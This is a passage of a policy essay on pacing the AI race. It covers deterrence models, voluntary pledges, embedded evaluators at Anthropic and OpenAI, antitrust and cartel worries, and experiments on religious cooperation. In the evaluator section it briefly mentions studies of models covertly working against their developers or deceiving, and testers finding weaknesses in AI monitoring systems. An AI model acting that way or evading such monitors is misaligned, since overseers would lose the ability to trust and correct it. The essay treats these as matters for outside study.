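These figures assume that the developer is certain its rival will pace. If it is unsure, and the penalty applies only to betraying a rival that paces, it needs to believe there is at least a 1/(*k* + *dL* − 1) chance that the rival will pace. With *k* = 0.5 and *L* = 5, a detection rate of 30% still requires complete certainty, while at 50% even odds are enough. Inspectors can also raise the developer's estimate directly by reporting what the rival is doing.

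A law that penalised all racing would go further. With the same 30% chance of losing 5, racing against a racing rival would bring 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while pacing would bring 0. The developer would then do at least as well by pacing as by racing, whatever it expected its rival to do, so it would no longer need to trust its rival.

Penalties do not always deter betrayal. If the gain rises from 2 to 8 while *k* stays at 0.5 and *L* at 5, even certain detection is not enough. *L* also includes only what others can still take from the cheat after they find out.

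The formula also treats conviction and penalties as independent, but a penalty may weaken conviction. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa that began fining parents for collecting their children late. Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine, apparently because parents came to see lateness as something they could pay for. A small fine for exceeding a computing cap could likewise lower *k* by more than it added in expected penalties.

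### A model of pledges in an AI race

Some developers might prefer a voluntary pledge, with penalties only for those who sign it and then break it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a model to compare such a pledge with punishing everyone who takes risks.

In their model, two teams race towards a large prize. In each round, a team can take safety precautions, which cost money and keep its speed at 1, or skip them and move faster, for example at 1.5. The teams share a small market income in proportion to their speed, and the one that finishes first takes the prize. If the winner skipped precautions, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that destroys everything it has earned.

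When both teams are reckless, they finish 1.5 times as fast, so their average earnings per round are about 1.5 × (1 − *p*) times those of two careful teams. Two reckless teams therefore earn more than two careful ones if *p* is below one third, and less if it is above. But a reckless team racing a careful one takes the whole prize unless disaster strikes, and this advantage favours recklessness until *p* reaches about 78%. Between one third and 78%, the teams face a dilemma much like the one in the race game. For any reckless speed *s*, the dilemma runs from *p* = 1 − 1/*s* to *p* = 1 − 1/(3*s*).

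Han and colleagues then let the teams promise each other to take precautions. The promise takes effect only if both agree. A team that breaks it loses speed, either because the partner it cheated punishes it and slows down a little in doing so, or because an outside institution steps in. Nobody can punish a team that declined to sign. This gives five possible strategies:

| Strategy | Signs the pledge? | Behaviour in the race |
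|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Careful if the other team signs, reckless if not; punishes a partner that cheats |
| Signer who never punishes | Yes | The same, but leaves punishment to others |
| False signer | Yes | Always reckless |
| Open racer | No | Always reckless |
| Careful outsider | No | Always careful |

In a population of 100, the simulated teams tend to copy whoever is doing best and occasionally try a strategy at random, without reasoning about any of this. Han and colleagues calculated how much time the population would spend with each strategy in the long run. Open racers prevail when the risk of disaster is low, punishers when it is moderate and careful outsiders when it is high.

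The pledge does better than general punishment in two situations. The first is when punishment is effective and barely slows the punisher. General punishment then suppresses risk-taking even where *p* is so low that risk-taking is beneficial in the model, whereas the pledge exempts teams that race openly. The second is when punishment slows the punisher as much as the offender. General punishment then leaves a lot of recklessness at moderate risk, for example at *p* = 60%. The pledge reduces it because punishers are careful only with teams that sign, so teams that race openly cannot take advantage of their caution. By *p* = 75%, caution prevails under both systems. Weak punishment also lets some false signers survive. The results are similar when an institution does the punishing, but less good at moderate risk when it imposes a smaller penalty.

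None of these teams has a conscience, so the model supports the view that rivals can keep a pledge without one. The punishers resemble developers that offer to slow down only if others do. But the model leaves out the hardest part of checking, because teams always find out when a partner has cheated (*d* = 1 in the formula). Han and colleagues suppose that legal contracts could enforce the pledges, but in the United States such contracts would raise the antitrust problem.

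The case against over-regulation also depends on the model's assumption that a disaster hurts only the reckless winner. Under that assumption, a 30% chance of disaster can be worth accepting for a 50% increase in speed. If a disaster also hurt the careful team and the public, recklessness would stop being beneficial at a much lower risk, and punishing everyone would do harm in fewer cases. The argument for a pledge rests partly on the fact that regulators cannot know the risk of a new technology in advance. The same uncertainty makes it hard to tell when leaving open racers alone would be safe.

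### Evaluators inside the companies

Raising *d* in practice means letting outsiders see what a company is doing. In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Rivals had already opened up to the same outsider. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models.

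According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and talking to other organisations. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require it to remove some confidential information.

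In November, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which is close to what a pacing agreement would have to limit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose how far they rested on redacted material. Competitors therefore learned METR's conclusions but could not check most of the reasons for them. They had to trust METR, without the kind of check a Maghribi merchant could make by comparing several letters from the same port.

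Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. On 16 November, the company announced pilots with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms, and Mowshowitz (2026) collects others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

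| Evaluator at OpenAI | Announced scale | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models |
| Transluce | Six weeks on site | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
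| Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | What happens inside models during training |

The assessors see less than an employee would. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to staff (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

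Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but judged that they did not fulfill Altman's promise.

Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to other ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.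 Close contacts helped the merchants share news, but they may make an auditor reluctant to accuse friends.

METR has shown that it can find problems. It reports that testers in three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI found new vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor AI agents. It also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, which should help with staffing. But Gyges's point about authority still holds, because a bank supervisor has legal powers, while METR can do little more than publish its findings.

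It is also unclear what evaluators should measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature while there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might escape human control. The pace of development is easier to measure, since an evaluator can track how much computing power a company uses for research, but the subjects announced for OpenAI's pilots do not include this. As of early December, the evaluators were mostly studying whether models were safe, so a rival would learn little from them about whether OpenAI had slowed down.

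### Laws, standards and antitrust waivers

Penalties had made less progress than inspection. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks in the voluntary White House accord. A company should monitor its models, have an internal team test the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves." President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

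Amodei has asked for binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that preceded his calls for pacing, he proposed that qualified outsiders test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

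His November essay widened this into five principles for legislation:

- companies must assess the risks of their models;
- models must undergo testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators must have access to the companies;
- speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors;
- the law must provide for pacing the frontier as a whole.

Risk assessments, audits and evaluators would mainly raise the chance of detecting a breach, while the speed limits would define what counts as one. How much a company lost once caught would depend on the penalties Congress set. Amodei also wants existing liability to remain, so that a company that obeyed the new law could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness, and he wants states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,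 agrees on both points. In early December the principles were still what Amodei had called an early outline of possible legislation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had objected to Amodei's September plan on the grounds that the head of the company winning the race should not set the pace.

State laws were further along but did less to restrain developers. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires safety frameworks and incident reports from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Developers can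 meet these disclosure and audit requirements while still racing each other.

A standards body could decide what evaluators should measure. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, though this lets them write the rules they must follow. Amodei has suggested that the United States and its adversaries might agree to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. Huamani and Chan reported that he considered this harder than banning a few obviously dangerous uses of AI and easier than limiting the speed of self-improvement.

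An antitrust exemption would allow competitors to agree on limits and penalties that might otherwise be illegal. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right, since a company can hire evaluators on its own but takes a legal risk if it agrees with a rival to train smaller models. The companies still had no exemption in early December.

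A waiver might disappoint even a company acting in good faith, because it would make an agreement lawful without making anyone keep it. The developers would still have to give an inspector access and accept a penalty large enough to deter violations. Limiting the waiver to agreements that include both, and that a regulator supervises, would partly answer the objection about cartels. But such a waiver would need most of the rules and enforcement that a statute needs, and a statute could also bind developers that refused to sign.

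## The case that shared belief makes the rivalry worse

So far, conviction could only help, because the internal penalty for betrayal, *k*, was never below zero. But some developers may believe it is their duty to win the race. They would feel guilty about holding back, which makes *k* negative, so outside checks would have to be stronger to deter them. With *k* = −1 and a loss of 5 if caught, an inspector would have to detect 60% of betrayals to deter such a developer, compared with 40% for one with no convictions.

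### Safety as a reason to be first

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who thought AI was dangerous. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. In an interview with the website LessWrong the following year, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century." When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale, according to Cade Metz's history *Genius Makers* (2021).

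That did not reassure everyone who shared their fears. In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity was almost certain to develop AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. The two men and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. In the announcement, *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would be important to have "a leading research institution" that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. OpenAI's 2018 charter was more explicit about the need to lead, stating that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

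Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before he left with several colleagues to start Anthropic in 2021. He writes that they expected the whole industry to pose less risk with a careful company in it than without one. TechCrunch's *Anthropic's $5B, 4-Year Plan to Take On OpenAI* (2023) quoted a fundraising document in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up."

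These documents give the founders' own reasons, which are naturally flattering. The founders may also have wanted money, fame or the pleasure of the science, and Google would probably have pursued advanced AI without these founders. But their stated reasoning could lead even a company with no interest in profit to race.

Suppose a company thinks a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening if it builds powerful AI first and a 30% chance if its rival does. At equal speeds each is equally likely to be first, so the company puts the overall risk at 20%. By speeding up alone it could raise its chance of being first to 80%, which would cut the risk to 14%. Suppose also that each company that speeds up adds 5 percentage points to the danger, whoever wins. The company's estimates of the risk are then:

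| | Rival keeps its pace | Rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its pace | 20% | 31% |
| Company speeds up | 19% | 30% |

To a developer that believes it is safer than its rival, speeding up seems to make the world slightly safer whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, though they cannot both be right about which of them is safer. Both therefore speed up, and each now puts the risk at 30%, when it could have been 20% if neither had.

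In this example, speeding up looks worthwhile only if the company thinks its rival is at least 17 percentage points more dangerous than itself. A company could be terrified of AI and still see no reason to race if it trusted its rivals to be about as careful as itself. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached a related conclusion in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, teams take more risks the more they dislike the idea of another team winning.

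### Loyalty to one group and hostility to others

People who make sacrifices for their own group may also be more willing to harm its rivals. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, used a computer model to explore how these two tendencies could have evolved together in early humans. In the model, an altruist gives up something to help the group. A parochial person is hostile to other groups and gives up the benefits of dealing with them. Both do worse than their neighbours. For example, an altruist who gives up 1 unit to produce 2 units, shared among a group of 26, gets back less than 0.1.

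| | Tolerant | Parochial |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | Helps the group and gains from dealing with outsiders | Helps the group and fights for it |
| **Non-altruist** | Contributes nothing and gains from dealing with outsiders | Hostile to outsiders but will not fight |

In each generation, every group meets another. The chance of a peaceful meeting is the tolerant share of one group multiplied by the tolerant share of the other, so if 80% of each group are tolerant, 64% of meetings are peaceful and 36% are hostile. A hostile meeting is more likely to become a war when one side has many more fighters. War kills 14% of the fighters on both sides. If the winners' share of fighters is 20 percentage points higher, the war also kills half of the losing side's civilians. The winners' children take the places of the dead, which spreads the winners' traits.

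In this model, altruism alone dies out because selfish members do better, and hostility alone dies out because tolerant members gain from dealing with outsiders. The two traits can survive together because groups with many parochial altruists, who have both, win wars. The simulated population was usually either warlike and full of parochial altruists, or peaceful and full of tolerant people who made no sacrifices for anyone. That is discouraging for pacing, which needs people who will make sacrifices and also get along with their rivals.

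However, *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) reports that most scholars now find the model implausible as an account of genetic evolution. The researchers ran five studies with 1,121 participants to test whether it might instead describe how people's attitudes change within a lifetime or a few generations. They measured how people divided money between themselves and a member of their own group, and then between a member of their own group and an outsider.

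Some of the results fit the model. Among 193 supporters of two rival German football clubs, those who were both generous to fellow fans and biased against the other club spent the most on helping their own side at the other's expense. But in four of the five studies, people who were more generous to their own group tended to be less biased against outsiders. Among the Nyangatom, an Ethiopian people who regularly fight their neighbours, the two traits were unrelated. When 425 American Democrats and Republicans could also help their own side without harming the other, generosity predicted harmless giving much better than it predicted harmful giving.

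Staff can be loyal to their company without being hostile to its competitors. Kibbutz members have favoured their own group in experiments, but this is milder than wanting to hurt outsiders. In the last of the five studies, 236 Americans were slightly more biased when they thought the two groups were in intense conflict, although they were no more generous to their own side. Company heads who describe AI development as a battle might similarly make their staff more biased.

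### Why a better offer can make things worse

In *What Sustains Wars*, the anthropologist Scott Atran (2025) calls people willing to fight and die for a cause "devoted actors". They hold certain values sacred and feel inseparable from their group. To measure this feeling, researchers show people a small circle labelled "Me" and a larger one for the group, and ask how much the two should overlap. Those who choose complete overlap are more willing to make extreme sacrifices.

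In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) presented possible peace deals to Israeli settlers and to Palestinian refugees and students. Each deal required them to give up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Adding material benefits made people with sacred values angrier and more supportive of violence. They became less opposed when the other side also made a painful symbolic concession.

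If a company's staff came to see being the first to build safe AI as a sacred mission, rivals could not persuade them to hold back by offering a share of the profits, and might offend them by trying. A rival might achieve more by admitting that it had been wrong to dismiss a danger.

Shunning a company that broke an agreement could also backfire. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* reviews evidence that exclusion makes people who identify strongly with their group behave more extremely on its behalf. Disagreement from peers may be more likely to soften such people's positions. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* describes brain scans of supporters of a radical Islamist group in Barcelona. When they saw that peers disagreed with them, a region involved in weighing downsides was more active in those who were more sensitive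 to peer influence. The researchers took this as a sign that people can become more flexible in how they defend sacred values.

Most of this research concerns wars and violent movements, whereas AI researchers can resign and few of them would die for their employer. The findings are a warning about what could happen if a company's mission became sacred, but they do not measure how many people in the industry already consider it sacred.

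### Splits among people who mostly agree

In 1693, Anabaptists in Switzerland and Alsace began to divide over how strictly to shun expelled members. Both sides were pacifists who baptised only adults, and an outsider would have struggled to tell them apart. The stricter side, led by Jakob Ammann, became the Amish, as Steven Nolt recounts in *A History of the Amish* (1992). Developers who agreed to pace their work would also have to decide how to treat those who broke the rules, and they could split over that decision.

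People worried about AI have repeatedly split. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create a dictatorship using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. For the same reason, they objected to a plan that might have given Musk absolute control of OpenAI. Musk left its board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive and that it was better to leave with people you trust. That year Sutskever, who had taken part in the board's brief removal of Altman, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

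Power, money and personal distrust also played a part in these disputes, and companies without a mission lose staff to start-ups too. But each split added another competitor that would have to cooperate for pacing to work. In the earlier example, four rivals each had an 80% chance of pacing. Adding a fifth with the same chance would lower the chance that all of them pace from 41% to 33%.

To prevent a race in the final stage of AGI development, OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualified, and it might be reluctant to choose one founded by people who had left because they disagreed with its leaders.

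### Safety as cover for a cartel

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that two groups gain when a town bans Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists get the law they believe in, and bootleggers get a day without competition from legal sellers. The bootleggers can stay quiet while the Baptists make the moral case. Critics of pacing suspect leading AI companies of making the moral case for it while also standing to gain from reduced competition.

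In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, from the Canadian AI company Cohere, chief executive Aidan Gomez called their request for an antitrust exemption "a cartel by any other name" and gave two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three credit rating agencies without publishing how others could qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. Companies paid these agencies to rate their bonds, and the agencies later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In Europe, carmakers argued in the 1980s that they needed an antitrust exemption to control who sold and serviced their cars, because cars were so complex and safety-critical.

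The first precedent is a serious warning about embedded evaluators, because a short list of approved evaluators could fail in the same way if they depended on the companies they assessed. Neither precedent proves that the fear of AI is insincere. Gomez also has competing commercial interests, since rules written by larger competitors could raise Cohere's costs, but a slowdown at the frontier would help the company catch up.

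David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI czar to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture," Berkowitz reported. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks wants product liability, not government approval, to discipline AI companies.

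His dare to slow down alone would not reveal who was sincere. A cartel would refuse, but so would a company that honestly wanted to slow down and feared that its rivals would overtake it.

In October, Sacks made a more specific objection to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him predicting that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley." A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. A bill aimed only at the leaders could avoid this by raising the threshold as the frontier advances, and critics would have better grounds to suspect a company that resisted such a change.

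Some supporters of regulation share this worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants AI rules but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them. In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that the White House accord gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties.

Others doubt that the companies could sustain a cartel. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, argues that technology executives are too competitive, and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta certainly does not want to join one. Cartel members must also trust each other not to cheat, so the distrust that makes pacing difficult would make collusion difficult too. Leading companies could more easily agree on rules that burdened smaller firms while they continued to race each other, which would reduce competition without making AI safer.

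### Amodei's "Race to the Top"

Amodei's main answer to the charge that safety-minded companies feed the race is what he calls the "Race to the Top," in which Anthropic would show that responsible practices are possible and market-like forces would push other companies to adopt them. Competitors could use its published safety research, and good practices would attract talented people whom other companies also wanted. He does not use the term to mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

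His example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice (X). He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure.

Amodei admits "a real tension" in this strategy. It works better for the leading company, which can push others harder to improve, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension but thinks its record supports the strategy overall. In a footnote, he adds that a company not in the lead can still use the strategy, with less effect.

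Mowshowitz uses that concession against him, arguing that Anthropic is racing toward both superintelligence and better safety practices, and encouraging others to do the same. If its best practices are still far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the improvement does not justify the extra speed, especially when Anthropic could have set an example from second place. He likes the recruitment example but suspects that some candidates praise a given practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what recruits care about.

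The recruitment example is good evidence that practices can spread between companies that do not trust each other. But a practice that attracts better staff may pay for itself, in which case adopting it is not restraint. The market is less likely to reward a company for slowing down.

### When conviction no longer responds to evidence

In *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* (2019), the philosopher Paul Katsafanas describes fanatics as people who hold a value sacred and need to treat it as unconditional to keep their sense of self intact. He says that they feel threatened when others do not accept the value, and that they identify with a group that shares it.

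For belief to bind rivals in the way Robert Frank's theory describes, they must hold convictions they cannot drop when those convictions become inconvenient. But people who cannot drop a conviction may also keep it when the evidence turns against it. A company that was certain of its own carefulness could interpret almost anything as a reason to stay ahead. It would take an accident at a rival as proof that the rival was careless, and dangerous behaviour by its own model as proof that it was good at finding problems. Someone equally certain that AI development must stop could dismiss every sign that a model was safe.

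Amodei presents himself as open to changing course. The speed of recent progress has helped convince him that developers need to slow down, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. That promise would be more credible if the company said in advance what evidence would change its mind and let outsiders examine that evidence. Developers could also commit firmly to a procedure, such as pausing whenever a model fails a named test, while remaining open-minded about how dangerous AI is.

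### What a belief shared across companies would change

A developer's argument for going first depends on the belief that it is more careful than its rivals. If developers thought their rivals were just as careful, speeding up would only add danger. Staff should also be less hostile towards competitors if they see themselves as part of a wider profession, as the employees from several companies who signed a joint statement may do.

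But a wider group still has outsiders. American developers who trusted one another might direct the same suspicion at Chinese ones. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's warning that companies in democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian states allows.

Companies that share a belief can split over it or become closed-minded, however many of them hold it. The charge that they are acting as a cartel becomes stronger as more of the leading companies share the belief, because a cartel needs several members. A belief held widely enough to ease the rivalry could therefore also make collusion easier, which is a good reason to give customers and smaller developers a say in any agreement.

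## Does religious commitment increase costly cooperation?

To test whether religion makes people more cooperative, anthropologists, economists and psychologists have given believers real money and measured how much they kept, since anyone can claim to be generous on a questionnaire. None of these experiments involved companies, and the sums rarely exceeded a couple of days' wages. But the experiments are the most direct evidence of how much people who share a faith will give up for each other, and of whether they will do the same for outsiders.

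### An envelope of money on the kibbutz

Kibbutzim are Israeli communes whose members traditionally share all their income equally. *Does It Pay To Pray?* (Ruffle and Sosis, 2003) describes a game that 558 members of 18 kibbutzim played at home. Two anonymous members of the same kibbutz had access to an envelope of 100 shekels, then worth about $25, and each privately decided how much to take. If their requests totaled more than 100 shekels, both got nothing. Otherwise, each kept what they had taken, and the researchers increased the remainder by half and split it equally between them.

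If a player takes *x*, the partner takes *y* and the total is no more than 100, the player ends up with

*x* + 0.75 × (100 − *x* − *y*) = 75 + 0.25*x* − 0.75*y*.

So each extra shekel a player takes earns that player a quarter of a shekel and costs the partner three quarters. Two players who take nothing get 75 each, and two who take 50 get 50 each. But a player whose partner takes nothing can get 100 by emptying the envelope. Taking little is therefore a sacrifice, though it can also be a precaution against the two players together taking more than 100. To distinguish these motives, the researchers asked players how much they expected their partner to take.

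Seven of the kibbutzim were Modern Orthodox, and the researchers matched them with secular ones of similar size and wealth.

| Players | Number | Average taken (shekels) | Expected partner to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious men who attend synagogue daily | 68 | 27.2 | 36.1 |
| Religious men who attend less often | 34 | 33.1 | 42.6 |
| Religious women | 108 | 33.7 | 41.0 |
| Secular men | 170 | 30.1 | 39.2 |
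| Secular women | 172 | 30.5 | 43.0 |

Orthodox Judaism requires men, but not women, to pray in a group three times a day. The men who went to synagogue every day took the least. Among the women, attendance made no difference to how much they took. Ruffle and Sosis attribute this to the fact that nobody expects women to attend, so others learn little about them from it. But only five of the 102 women who answered went several times a week or more, so the study could hardly have detected an effect of daily prayer on women.

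Religious kibbutz members as a whole were no more generous than secular ones, taking an average of 31.8 shekels compared with 30.3. After adjusting for differences such as what players expected of their partners and how much of their lives they had spent on the kibbutz, Ruffle and Sosis estimate that men who prayed daily took about 10 shekels less than secular members. Without those adjustments, the gap is about 3 shekels. If two men had each taken the daily worshippers' average, each would have earned about 1.5 shekels, or roughly 40 American cents, more than each member of an average secular pair.

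Men who prayed daily also expected their partners to take less. On the religious kibbutzim, players took about half a shekel more for every extra shekel they expected their partner to take. This fits the race game, in which a developer's own conscience and its estimate of its rival, *q*, both matter. Praying together may have helped partly by giving the men reason to trust one another. But the study cannot show that prayer made anyone more cooperative, because cooperative men may be more willing to attend communal prayer, as Ruffle and Sosis acknowledge.

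Some secular sacrifices were also associated with cooperation. Members of secular kibbutzim who worked outside the commune, often in well-paid professions, had to hand over their salaries. They took about 6 shekels less than other members, after similar adjustments. Members who ate more often in the communal dining hall also took slightly less, but going to films, dances and meetings made no difference. The salary result gives some reason to hope that professional conviction could encourage some of the cooperation that religious conviction does.

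### When the partner was an outsider

A second experiment used the same envelope task but paired some kibbutz members with people from towns and cities. Ruffle and Sosis (2003), in *Cooperation and the In-Group-Out-Group Bias*, expected kibbutz members to treat these partners as well as they treated fellow members, because kibbutz members had chosen a life of sharing and volunteered for army combat units and community projects far more often than other Israelis.

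The 110 members who played with someone from their own kibbutz took 29.6 shekels on average. The 61 who played with a city resident took 35.2, almost the same as the city residents took (35.6). Players in these mixed pairs knew only that their partner lived somewhere else.

Distrust explains little of the difference, since members expected fellow members to take 40.4 shekels and outsiders to take 41.3. They seem to have been less willing to sacrifice for an outsider, even one they expected to behave about as well as a fellow member. In the race game's terms, their internal cost *k* was lower when the person they might exploit was an outsider. The researchers do not describe these four kibbutzim as religious, so the experiment is evidence about a shared way of life rather than faith.

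Members born on a kibbutz took about 7 shekels more from a fellow member than those who had joined. Ruffle and Sosis conclude that much of the kibbutzim's cooperation came from the kind of people who chose to join, and less from how the kibbutzim raised their children. On religious kibbutzim, members who had spent more of their lives there also took more, except for men who prayed daily. An AI company that attracts idealists could likewise have a cooperative staff without changing anyone's values, and that staff's commitment might fade unless something renews it.

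John Orbell and colleagues found a similar limit to religious cooperation in *Religion, Context, and Constraint Toward Strangers* (1992). They had students in Logan, Utah, and Eugene-Springfield, Oregon, play a prisoner's dilemma in groups. Students' ratings of their own religiousness did not predict whether they cooperated. More frequent church attendance did, but only among Mormons in Logan, and the correlations were weak (0.15 to 0.27). About three quarters of Logan's residents were Mormon, so these players probably assumed their partners were Mormon too. The researchers did not test whether they would cooperate with partners they knew were not Mormon.

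### Ritual and reputation in Brazil, India and Mauritius

Researchers have looked for the same pattern in places where people's rituals and reputations affect their daily lives. *Religious signaling and prosociality* (Northover, Quillien and colleagues, 2024) reviews much of this work and reports the effect sizes.

Montserrat Soler asked 253 followers of Candomblé, an Afro-Brazilian religion, how closely they kept its practices, such as attending feasts, avoiding forbidden foods and wearing white on Fridays. Of these, 199 also played a game in which they could put money into a common pool for members of their own place of worship. More observant players contributed more. A player one standard deviation more observant than another, a typical difference between people, contributed 0.22 standard deviations more. Observance was more strongly related to how much help people said they had given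 in the past (0.31 standard deviations), perhaps because observant people are more inclined to overestimate the help they gave.

Eleanor Power spent 20 months in two villages in South India, where Hindus and Christians live together. Some villagers thank a goddess by walking across hot coals or having spears put through their skin. They risk their reputations as well as their bodies, because others may take a fall on the coals as a sign that the goddess disapproves of them. Power's team asked 782 adults, 97% of the adult population, to name generous villagers. The odds of being named were 1.83 times as high for people who worshipped at a temple or church every week.

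These villagers were also slightly more likely to have relationships in which each person turned to the other for loans, childcare or help in finding work. In Power's example, two women of the same caste with one friend in common had a 4.1% chance of supporting each other in this way. The chance rose to 4.6% if one of them worshipped weekly, or to 4.4% if she had instead performed a costly public ritual in the past year. Repeated possession by a deity lowered it to 3.5%, so an extreme display does not always earn trust. Power's results are valuable because a loan between neighbours involves higher stakes than the small sums researchers hand out in experiments. But neighbours may call devout people generous because they expect them to be.

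The most painful ritual in this research is the kavadi, which Hindus in Mauritius perform during the festival of Thaipusam. Participants pierce their bodies with needles and hooks, drag heavy carts by hooks in their backs for more than four hours and climb barefoot to a temple. In *Extreme Rituals Promote Prosociality* (2013), Dimitris Xygalatas and colleagues compared people who had just performed or watched the kavadi with people who had just joined in prayers and singing at the same festival. According to UConn Today's *The Puzzle of Extreme Rituals*, the researchers paid everyone 200 rupees, roughly two days' pay for an unskilled worker, for answering some questions and then asked for a donation.

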